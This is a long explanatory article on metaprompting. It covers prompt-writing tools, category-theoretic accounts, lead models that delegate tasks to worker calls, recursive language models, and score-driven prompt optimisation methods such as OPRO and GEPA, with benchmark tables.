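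The model specifies the length and syntax of the output, preferably JSON for structured data. The metaprompt forbids wrapping JSON in code block markers, presumably because they could cause errors in a program that accepts only pure JSON. The model may also write one to three examples, with placeholders in square brackets for complicated content. If an example is shorter than a real case would be, the model should note this in the prompt so that the task model does not imitate its length.

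OpenAI also wants the prompt to include fixed material, such as grading criteria, because it considers this material safe from *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The company wrote the criteria itself, but an email could come from anyone. Finally, the model must return only the prompt, because an opening such as "Here is your improved prompt" would become part of the next call.

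OpenAI's variant for revising an existing prompt makes the model assess that prompt first. The model answers short questions about the prompt's structure, examples and order of reasoning, rates its specificity from 1 to 5, and states in at most 30 words what to change. The scaffold then removes this assessment and keeps only the new prompt. Another variant, for spoken output, calls for short sentences and examples with at least four exchanges, so that the task model does not lecture.

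Anthropic's *Metaprompt* (2024) teaches mainly by example. It tells Claude to write for an assistant that is "eager, helpful, but inexperienced and unworldly", and then shows about half a dozen tasks with finished instructions for each. One task is a two-sentence request for a customer service agent who answers from an FAQ. The finished instructions also cover questions outside the FAQ, abusive customers and attempts to trick the agent, and they require the agent to find relevant quotations before answering. The examples show Claude how much a short request leaves out. Anthropic designed the tool for single questions and answers, not long conversations, and warns that the resulting prompts may not be optimal.

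Both metaprompts usually produce a prompt that developers can reuse. The model writes the instructions once, and after that only the email or the customer's question changes. In the essay example, by contrast, the model wrote a new prompt for one essay.

### A test on news summaries

OpenAI tested a much shorter metaprompt in *Meta Prompting*, a guide in its developer cookbook that is unrelated to Suzgun and Kalai's paper of nearly the same name. OpenAI started with a plain request to summarise a news article. It then instructed o1-preview, a reasoning model, to make the request more detailed and to include the type of news, tags and sentiment analysis. The rewritten prompt specified a labelled part for each of these and for the summary.

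A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then used each prompt to summarise 100 items from the BBC's website. GPT-4o scored every summary from 1 to 5 on categorisation, keywords and tags, sentiment analysis, clarity and structure, and detail and completeness. According to the cookbook, the original prompt's summaries already scored well on clarity and structure, and the rewritten prompt significantly improved the other four scores.

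But the scoring criteria favoured the rewritten prompt. Three of the four criteria on which scores improved are features that o1-preview was told to add, and the fourth, completeness, is defined partly as having all three. A plain summary loses points for omitting a sentiment analysis that the original prompt didn't request. The test therefore shows that o1-preview could turn a list of requested features into a prompt that GPT-4o mini followed. Showing that it writes good prompts would require comparing its prompt with one that a person wrote from the same list.

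The judge gave the more sensible answer lower scores on one item, a page that contained only a notice to enable JavaScript. Under the original prompt, the model summarised the notice as if it were an article and scored 2 for categorisation and 3 for keywords. Under the rewritten prompt, it replied that it could not provide a summary and scored 1 on both.

The cookbook's code also had a small fault: the rewritten prompt ended with a placeholder for the article, but the code left it unfilled and added the article after it. The model could still find the article because it came next. If the placeholder had been in the middle of the prompt, it would have stayed there unfilled, and the article would have come after the remaining instructions.

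### Current prompt-writing tools

All three companies now offer a button that runs a metaprompt. OpenAI's sample code for its generator calls GPT-5.6. OpenAI also has a prompt optimizer, which revises a prompt according to the company's current advice. The platform that supports another version, which learned from developers' ratings and test results, was due to close on 30 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the same date for the end of reusable prompts stored on the company's servers and tells developers to move them into their own code.

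Anthropic announced its generator in *Generate better prompts in the developer console* (2024) and later added an improver. Anthropic says the improver finds any examples in the old prompt, drafts a new version with clearly marked sections, adds instructions for reasoning, and then rewrites the examples to demonstrate that reasoning. The resulting prompts lead to longer and slower responses, so Anthropic suggests simpler ones where speed or cost matters. The Decoder noted in *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console* that the improver did not test new prompts against benchmarks at launch.

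Google's assistant in Vertex AI Studio, which some of Google's documentation calls Agent Studio, can also write a prompt from a stated objective. Google Cloud's *Use AI-powered prompt writing tools* explains that the user can refine the prompt by running it, commenting on the response or picking a ready-made comment such as "More casual", and applying the change.

With these tools, a person normally sees the new prompt before using it. OpenAI advises developers to always test and read an optimised prompt first, because it can do worse than the original on some inputs. Other systems leave out this human check and either select prompts by their test scores or train a model to write them.

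### Two accounts from category theory

Two groups have described metaprompting with category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them, and two arrows combine into one if the first ends where the second begins. A *functor* maps one category to another and preserves how the arrows combine.

Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2023), in *Meta Prompting for AI Systems*, use one category for tasks and another for prompts. Take the task of summarising a report. Let $f$ change it to summarising the report as key points, and let $g$ change that to giving the key points in West Frisian, a language of the northern Netherlands. The functor $\mathcal{M}$ turns each change to the task into an edit to the prompt, and has to satisfy

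$$\mathcal{M}(g \circ f) = \mathcal{M}(g) \circ \mathcal{M}(f)$$

The left side of the equation makes both changes in a single edit, while the right side makes two edits, first for key points and then for West Frisian. Both sides must produce the same prompt. The equation would fail if the language edit overwrote the line about key points, so the rule rules out losing an instruction this way.

The proof takes one line, because preserving combinations is part of the definition of a functor. Zhang and colleagues make clear that a model that writes prompts doesn't automatically obey the rule, so someone has to check that it does or build the rule in. The equation also applies only to prompts, not answers. A model could receive a perfectly composed prompt and still write the key points in Dutch, or miss the most important one.

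They extend the idea to repeated edits, with one model proposing changes to a prompt and another answering questions under the result. If $p_i$ is the current prompt and $s_i$ the next edit, the function $\rho$ applies it:

$$p_{i+1} = \rho(p_i, s_i)$$

Grouping the edits differently does not affect the final prompt, but changing their order can. "Delete all examples" followed by "add an example" leaves one example, while the reverse order leaves none. The mathematics does not guarantee that the prompt will eventually stop changing or that the answers will improve.

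In the experiments, "meta-prompt" has yet another meaning: a template that sets out steps and an answer format but contains no worked examples. A model wrote these templates from a more general instruction, one for each of two mathematics tests. Zhang and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers for Qwen base models, which had no additional training to follow instructions:

| Test and model | Step-by-step baseline | Model-written template |
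|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 competition problems), Qwen-14B | 24.8 | 28.9 |
| MATH, Qwen-72B | 35.2 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K (1,319 school problems), Qwen-14B | 61.3 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-72B | 78.9 | 83.5 |

The gains are consistent, and the larger model's gain on MATH is substantial. But the experiment didn't include a human-written template with the same structure, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the clear format and how much, if any, came from having a model write it. In another experiment, a model wrote one program that solved all 1,362 puzzles in a set of number games. Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing this with methods that query a model about every puzzle, since the program searched for the solutions.

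De Wynter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On Meta-Prompting*, treat prompts themselves as arrows. "Get key points" is an arrow from documents to lists of points, "Translate to West Frisian" is an arrow from texts to their translations, and the two combine into a chain. A metaprompt is an arrow of a different type:

$$\lambda : Y \to Z^X$$

Here $Y$ is the user's material, $X$ is the task description, $Z$ is the output, and $Z^X$ is the set of prompts that lead from $X$ to $Z$. So $\lambda$ takes a document and returns a prompt suited to it. Fixing the document leaves an instruction for handling it, just as fixing one number in a multiplication at 3 leaves the instruction "multiply by 3".

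De Wynter and colleagues prove that one metaprompt can serve two unrelated tasks, as long as its input includes a description of the task. This matches OpenAI's metaprompt, which is the same whether the developer wants to sort emails or draft poems. They also prove that any metaprompt in their framework can be transformed into any other, but acknowledge that this can't establish which of two metaprompts is better.

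Their further claim, that metaprompting will always outperform fixed prompts, rests on an informal argument. A metaprompt can adapt the wording to each document, and a fixed prompt can't. One way to make this exact is to let $q(f, y)$ be the quality of the output when prompt $f$ meets document $y$, and to let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over documents:

$$\max_{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\,[q(\lambda(y), y)] \;\geq\; \max_{f}\, \mathbb{E}\,[q(f, y)]$$

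The best possible way of choosing prompts is at least as good as the best single prompt, because it could choose that prompt every time. But an actual model may choose badly. If a fixed prompt scores 7 out of 10 on each of two documents, and a metaprompt produces prompts that score 9 and 4, the fixed prompt has the higher average, 7 to 6.5. De Wynter and colleagues assume that the model follows its instructions correctly, which a developer would need to check.

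They also tested the claim with GPT-4 on two writing tasks, using 300 sampled texts for each. In one task the model suggested ways to improve a text, and in the other it suggested ways to continue a text or connect two passages. Three professional annotators imagined that they had written the texts and ranked six prompts for each, three written by GPT-4 and three fixed. They ranked the six outputs separately. GPT-4's prompts reached the top three about 70 per cent of the time, but the resulting outputs did so only about 60 per cent of the time. A random order would give 50 per cent, and the differences were statistically significant.

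The fixed prompts were also weak baselines. Those for improving a text were requests to make it more concise, make it longer or explain it to a five-year-old, and those for continuing a text included an empty prompt. For an essay about hobbies, GPT-4 could propose adding details to support the writer's claim that hobbies refresh the mind, which is more relevant than a generic request. The annotators preferred instructions tailored to the text over generic ones, but the study included no tailored instructions written by a person.

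## A lead model that writes tasks for other calls

A *lead model* writes prompts in the middle of a job, unlike the tools just described. It divides the job into tasks, writes a prompt for each, and uses the results of earlier tasks to write later prompts. Each task runs as a *worker call*. The lead and worker are often the same model with different prompts.

### The loop, step by step

Suzgun and Kalai's scaffold in *Meta-Prompting* is an early and simple version. It keeps a history $H$, which begins with a fixed metaprompt and the user's question. In round $t$, the lead model receives the whole history and produces an output:

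$$y_t = \text{LM}(H_t)$$

The scaffold searches $y_t$ for a task, which the lead model has to write between triple quotation marks after the name of an "expert". If there is one, the scaffold puts it into a short template $t_{\text{exp}}$, calls the model on the result, and adds the answer $z_t$ to the history:

$$z_t = \text{LM}(t_{\text{exp}}(\text{task}_t)), \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus y_t \oplus t_{\text{mid}}(z_t)$$

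The sign $\oplus$ joins texts, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ adds instructions for the lead model's next turn. The published pseudocode leaves $y_t$ out of the new history, but the paper's sample history includes it. If the output contains a final answer instead of a task, the scaffold returns that answer and stops. If it contains neither, the scaffold adds an error message and continues the loop.

One of the paper's test tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four given numbers. Suppose the numbers are 6, 11, 12 and 13, and a first worker has proposed $(13 - 11) \times 12$. The lead model might then write:

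```
Expert Mathematician:
"""
Check a proposed answer to a number puzzle.
Rule: make 24 from 6, 11, 12 and 13, using each number
exactly once.
Proposed answer: (13 - 11) x 12
Does it follow the rule? If not, explain why.
"""
```

The second worker should reply that the 6 is missing. The lead model can then request another attempt, which might produce $6 \times (13 - 11) + 12$.

The worker receives only the text between the quotation marks. If the lead model had stated the rule above the quotation marks, the worker would have calculated 24 and approved the answer. Suzgun and Kalai report that their lead model occasionally left out information a worker needed in this way, even though they had warned it in the metaprompt that workers have no memory and need complete information every time.

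The lead model gets the same metaprompt for every kind of task. The metaprompt recommends having an expert, ideally two independent experts, confirm the final answer, and finishing within 15 rounds. The lead model can also call an "Expert Python" that can write and run code.

### What isolation does

Suzgun and Kalai wanted workers to have "fresh eyes". Language models tend to stick to their earlier mistakes, and a prompt that contains a wrong solution and its reasoning makes similar reasoning more likely. In the example, the second worker receives the proposed answer without the steps that led to it.

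Cognition found something similar with its coding agent Devin. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes a separate reviewer that checks Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58 per cent of them severe. According to Yan, this works best when the reviewer and the coding agent share no context beforehand. The reviewer then has to work backwards from the code, so it can question decisions that the coding agent accepted from the user, such as an insecure design. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the context, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

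A short context also helps in itself, because models often do worse as their prompts get longer, an effect known as context rot. After hours of work, a coding agent's prompt is full of files, error messages and abandoned approaches, while the reviewer starts with only the changed code. Workers also keep the lead model's context short. If a worker reads 40 files and returns one paragraph, the lead model's history grows by only that paragraph. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that this is the main value of a worker, ahead of any gain in speed, though the argument rests on a single incident.

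A reviewer that hasn't received the user's instructions may report a deliberate choice as a bug. In Cognition's system, the coding agent therefore uses its knowledge of those instructions to filter the reviewer's findings.

Isolation worked much less well in another Cognition experiment, in which a cheaper main model could call a more capable one for advice. Unlike a reviewer, which can find much of what it needs in the code, the adviser depended on what the main model had already found. The main model was poor at selecting the information its adviser needed, so the best simple solution was to send a copy of its entire context with a broad question such as "what should I do?" This was not enough if the main model had never opened an important file, because the adviser had no access to the contents either. The most useful reply was then an instruction to read the file and call again.

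### Results on eight tasks

Suzgun and Kalai tested their system with GPT-4 on eight tasks. In "geometric shapes", the model had to name a shape from the code that draws it. The school problems were in ten languages besides English, and each sonnet had to follow a rhyme scheme and contain three given words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Step by step" adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question. "Personas" has the model invent several characters and write a discussion among them in one shared text.

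| Task | Question alone | Step by step | Personas | Lead model | Lead model with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move | 36.4 | 32.8 | 17.2 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Game of 24 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 67.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 56.8 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| School maths problems | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 84.0 | 83.2 | 91.6 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
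| Programming puzzles | 31.1 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 32.7 | 45.8 |
| Sonnets | 62.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Sorting words | 80.4 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 99.6 |
| **Average** | **54.8** | **59.1** | **57.7** | **61.4** | **72.9** |

The full system beat the plain question by 18.1 points on average (the abstract gives 17.1, but the table's figures support 18.1). Most of this gain came from Python. Without it, the system's lead was 6.6 points over the plain question and only 2.3 points over the single sentence about thinking step by step. The Game of 24 accounts for 8 of the 18.1 points. A short program can try every combination of four numbers, and none of the baselines could run one. A fairer test of delegation would have given the baselines Python too.

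Suzgun and Kalai attribute the lead model's advantage over personas to fresh eyes, because the personas can all draw on the same text. But without Python, that advantage depends on the chess problems. On the other seven tasks, personas average 63.5 per cent and the lead model 62.0. In chess, the lead model usually had one expert propose a move and another verify it, and isolated workers may well be better at that kind of checking. The other tasks offer little support for a general benefit.

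The lead model chose its experts well for some tasks and poorly for others. For maths problems in languages such as Bengali, it typically had the problem translated into English, solved and checked, although nobody had told it to translate. For the geometric shapes task, it consulted graphic designers and geometers when an expert in the drawing code would have been more useful, and it did not write a program to identify the shapes. Prompting the model to think step by step scored 10 points higher on that task.

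It also reported failure more often, which is better than giving a confident wrong answer. In 100 Games of 24, all solvable, it reported finding no solution 9 times with Python and 15 times without, compared with 2 for the plain question.

These gains required more calls. Runs with Python averaged from 3.3 rounds for sorting words to 6.1 for programming puzzles, and the lead model had to process a longer history each round. The workers ran one after another, so the user had to wait for each one. GPT-3.5 benefited less than GPT-4, possibly because it was worse at playing roles and handling long histories.

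### Keeping the input outside the prompt

A lead model of this kind still has to receive the whole job in its own prompt, and it has to write a document out again to pass it to a worker. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) removes both requirements. O'Connor's self-programmed agents extend this design.

The scaffold stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session, and the lead model receives only a description of it, such as its length and its opening words. The model then writes code to inspect the input, and the scaffold runs the code. The session also contains a function that sends a prompt to another model. For a large collection of product reviews, the lead model might write:

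```
notes = []
for part in parts:
    notes.append(llm_query(
        f"List each complaint about delivery, with its "
        f"date. Reviews: {part}"))
result = llm_query(f"Count these by month: {notes}")
```

The session keeps its variables between rounds, but the lead model's history includes only a shortened version of what the code prints. The loop ends when the lead model gives an answer or names a variable that contains one. Because that variable can be longer than anything the model could write in one call, the length of the output has no fixed limit either.

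The code above is a small prompt chain, and a model wrote its two templates for this one job. The method therefore combines metaprompting's flexibility with a chain's reliable copying. It also scales better than writing out tasks one at a time, because the same few lines would make 1,001 calls for 1,000 parts.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with several others on long inputs. CodeQA asks questions about a collection of program files. BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several of 1,000 documents, between 6 and 11 million tokens in all, when GPT-5's context window holds 272,000. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of a long text and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. The scores below are for GPT-5, with the average cost per question in brackets where the paper gives one:

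| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no worker calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, one level | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
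| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

The paper's main results are median gains of 26 per cent over repeated summaries, 130 per cent over a coding agent that had the input in its prompt but could call other models, and 13 per cent over Claude Code. These gains are relative, so a rise from 46 to 56 on OOLONG is a 22 per cent gain. The Claude Code comparison also involves a different model, Claude Opus 4.1.

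The table shows that on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on a few files or documents, most of the improvement came from storing the input outside the prompt. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the one-level recursive design when it had the input in a file. Worker calls mattered more when almost every line was relevant. On OOLONG, removing them lowered the score from 56 to 36, because the lead model had to classify the lines with keyword searches instead. On OOLONG-Pairs, every further level of recursion helped GPT-5. The tests are fairly small, with 50 tasks for OOLONG and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

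The costs were moderate partly because the GPT-5 runs used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for worker calls. The median recursive run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs that had difficulty finding an answer raised the average.

A larger open model, Qwen3-Coder, was less successful. It scored 48 on OOLONG with one level of recursion but 26 with two, because it often made programming errors, as did its workers. It also needed an extra line in its metaprompt telling it to group material into fewer calls. Without this line, it tried to delegate everything and made thousands of calls for basic tasks. Zhang and colleagues also finetuned a small model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, to work this way.

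A further test suggests that these models still benefit from a human plan. LongCoT-mini consists of long problems with interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent of them alone and 50.6 per cent as a recursive model, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26 per cent to 5.6 per cent. Detailed hints on how to divide the problems raised the total to 65.6 per cent and the mathematics score to 32 per cent. The hints included instructions for the lead model to copy each question word for word, insert the verified answers it depended on, and leave all the solving to the workers.

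### Call and return

If workers can have workers of their own, it is natural to ask how much this adds. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, answer with a model that has just two commands. *Call* pauses the current context and opens a new one whose whole prompt is the task $q$. *Return* deletes the new context and adds only its answer $a$ to the paused one. The scaffold keeps the contexts in a stack:

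$$\text{call: } [\ldots, y] \to [\ldots, y, q] \qquad\qquad \text{return: } [\ldots, y, w] \to [\ldots, y \oplus a]$$

Here $y$ is the caller's text so far and $w$ is everything the worker has written. Only the last context in the stack has to fit into the model's window, and the scaffold can store the others elsewhere. The main theorem concerns the length $S(n)$ of the longest single context, where $n$ is the length of the input and $S(n) \geq n$:

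$$\mathsf{TIME}(2^{O(S(n))}) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}(O(S(n)), \infty, \infty)$$

The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in $S(n)$. The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with contexts no longer than a multiple of $S(n)$, given unlimited levels of recursion and unlimited total text. An enormous computation can therefore always be divided into short calls.

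A computer whose memory is a row of cells shows why. Each cell's content at step $t$ depends only on a few neighbouring cells at step $t - 1$. A call can therefore find the content of cell $i$ at step $t$ by making other calls about those cells at the step before, and so on back to the start. Each call needs little more than the original input and the numbers $i$ and $t$. In binary, a step number of a million takes only 20 digits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more.

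The drawback is the number of calls. If each question led to three more and nothing stored the answers, going back 20 steps would take about 3.5 billion calls at the last level alone. The theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but not that GPT-5 or any other trained model would divide the problem correctly or answer each question correctly.

The gain depends on deep recursion. With a fixed number of levels, a recursive model can solve exactly the problems that a single model can solve by repeatedly summarising its own work, and no method confined to one context can do better. Suzgun and Kalai's workers could not delegate further, so their system had no theoretical advantage over summarising, and any benefit had to come from greater accuracy on problems that both methods could in principle solve. Yang and colleagues also prove that a more elaborate scaffold is no more powerful than the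 simple call-and-return model under the same limits.

The theorem assumes that a context has room for the whole input, because $S(n)$ is at least $n$. Recursive language models address a different problem, in which the input can be far too long to fit in one context.

In the more controlled of their two experiments, Yang and colleagues trained small models from scratch to search for forced wins in Go on a four-by-four board. All the models learned from the same solver's searches. On positions that required longer searches than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the full search 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for a model that could erase and summarise its work and 1.0 per cent for one that wrote everything in a single text. This is good evidence that isolated contexts help, but the solver had determined what each worker should do, so the recursive model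 did not have to work out how to divide the task.

The other experiment used logic puzzles. A finetuned model with 3 billion parameters solved 64 per cent of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50, and beat larger models that had only been prompted. For these puzzles, the scaffold added the original problem to every worker's prompt.

### Lead models in commercial products

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes in detail how a commercial product, Claude's Research feature, uses the method. The lead model plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan outside its context, in case the scaffold has to cut a conversation that grows too long. It then writes tasks for several workers, which search in parallel and return their findings. If the findings leave gaps, the lead model can create more workers. At the end, a separate call matches the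 claims in the report to their sources.

At first, the lead model wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that a task needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A better task might have read:

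```
Objective: explain why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021.
Output: up to five findings, each with its source.
Sources: search company reports and the trade press first.
Boundaries: stop at the end of 2022. Another worker is
covering the present situation.
```

The last line contains something that the worker could not have discovered for itself, since it has no access to the other tasks.

The early system also sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead model's prompt for how many workers to create: one for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Small changes to this prompt could alter the workers' behaviour unpredictably, because all their instructions depended on it.

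On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 on its own by 90.2 per cent. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more text. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from the extra text rather than the quality of the lead model's instructions. Anthropic doesn't report how a single agent would have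 done with the same number of tokens.

Results can also lose detail on the way back to the lead model. Anthropic compares this to the game of telephone and suggests that workers save long outputs, such as code or reports, as files and return only a reference. The lead model can then pass on the reference without rewriting the contents.

In 2025 Anthropic considered most coding jobs a poor fit for such teams because they have fewer independent parts. Yan had argued more strongly against them the day before, saying that agents writing code in parallel make conflicting decisions about style and edge cases. By April 2026, Cognition had a version in which a manager Devin divides a large job among child Devins. Yan reports that the managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little information on, and to write as if the children had information that was only in the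 manager's context. Children also didn't pass on discoveries that affected the others' work unless Cognition arranged for it. Yan still recommends that only one agent make changes at a time, while the others contribute information and advice.

Delegation is now a standard feature of coding tools. In March 2026 the developer Simon Willison listed seven that supported it, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. Willison (2026) quotes an example prompt from the Codex documentation in which the user divides the repair of a settings page among three named agents: one reproduces the fault, one traces the code responsible, and one makes the smallest possible fix. Codex starts the agents, sends them further instructions and waits for their results, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

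According to the same page, Codex delegates only when the user explicitly asks. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a later release made this one of three settings. Another forbids delegation, and the third, "proactive", lets the system decide when a worker would be useful.

Google has previewed /swarm, a command in its coding platform Antigravity that turns one prompt into a team of agents. Users can assign design and code review to the most capable model while other agents build and test in parallel, and they can watch the team work. International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool* describes a demonstration in which a team turned old photographs and engineering drawings into an interactive exhibition about the building of the Eiffel Tower. The demonstration shows that a team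 can complete such a job from one prompt, but the article doesn't compare the team with a single agent.

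## Rewriting prompts according to test scores

A lead model writes most of its prompts for a single use, so nobody can test them first. A company that rates thousands of emails with the same prompt can test it, and can have a model revise it until the results improve. The *prompt writer* is the model that proposes prompts, and the *task model* answers questions under them. One model can do both jobs. An ordinary program runs the loop:

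1. Start with a prompt and some examples with known answers.
2. Run the task model on the examples and score its answers.
3. Give the prompt writer a metaprompt containing the current prompt and some information about how it did.
4. Score the new prompts in the same way.
5. Keep the best ones and repeat until the budget runs out.

As in other metaprompting, neither model's weights change. Everything the loop has learned is in the prompt, and restoring the old prompt undoes it.

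In symbols, the loop looks for the prompt

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)}\,[\,s(M(p + x),\, a)\,]$$

where $x$ is an input, $a$ its correct answer, $M(p + x)$ the task model's output and $s$ a score, usually from 0 to 1. The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers every input the prompt will ever meet. Nobody has all of those, so the loop uses the average over $n$ examples:

$$\hat{S}(p) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(M(p + x_i),\, a_i)$$

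A new prompt can raise $\hat{S}$ without raising the average that matters. It may fit the examples too closely, or the score $s$ may reward the wrong thing.

### What the prompt writer sees

The early methods differ mainly in how much the prompt writer learns about previous attempts. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes APE, a method that gives the writer no feedback. The model receives a few inputs with their outputs and guesses the instruction that turns each input into its output. For example, given "dog, dogs" and "leaf, leaves", it might write "Give the plural." The program tests many guesses on a few examples, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on more examples. The selected instructions did at least as well as human ones on each of 24 simple language tasks. Asking for variations on the best instructions added little,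 because the top one usually stayed the same.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which includes test scores in the metaprompt. The metaprompt lists the 20 best prompts so far, from lowest to highest score, along with three examples of the task. The prompt-writing model then produces eight new prompts per step. On school maths problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the task model, the search started from "Let's solve the problem" and eventually found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". That prompt scored 80.2 per cent on the test, compared with 71.8 for the familiar "Let's think step by step". Prompts with similar meanings could score very differently, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" got only 49.4. When the prompt-writing model produced 50 prompts in a single step, without feedback from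 scores, none beat the starting prompt.

A score shows that a prompt failed but not why. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) therefore had a model criticise the failures in writing, then used a further call to rewrite the prompt to address the criticism. The name is an analogy to gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust a network's weights in training. GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the new prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5, whose accuracy at counting objects rose from 77.8 to 91.9 per cent after 12 rounds of three examples each. All these task models are now old, and much of what the searches produced was advice to reason carefully, which current models often do unprompted.

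### GEPA as an algorithm

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written feedback with a growing pool of prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a program containing one or more prompts, a set of examples and a budget of *runs*, each of which is one attempt at one example. The scoring function returns text as well as a number, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed. GEPA divides the examples into a feedback set, which the prompt writer learns from, and a validation set, which it never sees. After scoring the starting prompt on the validation set, GEPA repeats these steps:

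1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on three feedback examples and save the *traces*, which record each question, the task model's response and its score.
3. Have the prompt writer read the traces and the feedback, work out what went wrong, and write a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three examples, and discard it unless it scores higher than its parent.
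5. Score a surviving version on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The metaprompt in step 3 instructs the prompt writer to infer a detailed description of the task, include any general strategy that worked, and copy any specialised facts from the traces into the new prompt, since the task model may not have them later. One starting prompt was only an instruction to write a second search query, given a question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version explains that the query should look for what is still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

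The "Pareto" part is the choice of parent in step 1. The obvious choice is the prompt with the best average, but the search then tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA looks at each validation example separately. Suppose three prompts have these scores on five examples:

| Prompt | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
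| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

GEPA removes R, because P does at least as well on every example and better on some. Q has the same average as R but stays, because only Q solves example 5. GEPA then chooses at random, in proportion to the number of examples $f(p)$ on which a prompt has the top score:

$$P(\text{choose } p) = \frac{f(p)}{\sum_q f(q)}$$

P has the top score on four examples and Q on two (they tie on example 3), so P becomes the parent two thirds of the time and Q one third. Later prompts can therefore build on whatever Q does right on example 5. On four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always choosing the prompt with the best average gained 6.1.

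### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an earlier method that also selects worked examples for the prompt, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. The table gives scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
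| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
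| **Average** | **45.23** | **48.91** | **47.84** | **54.85** | **3,936** |

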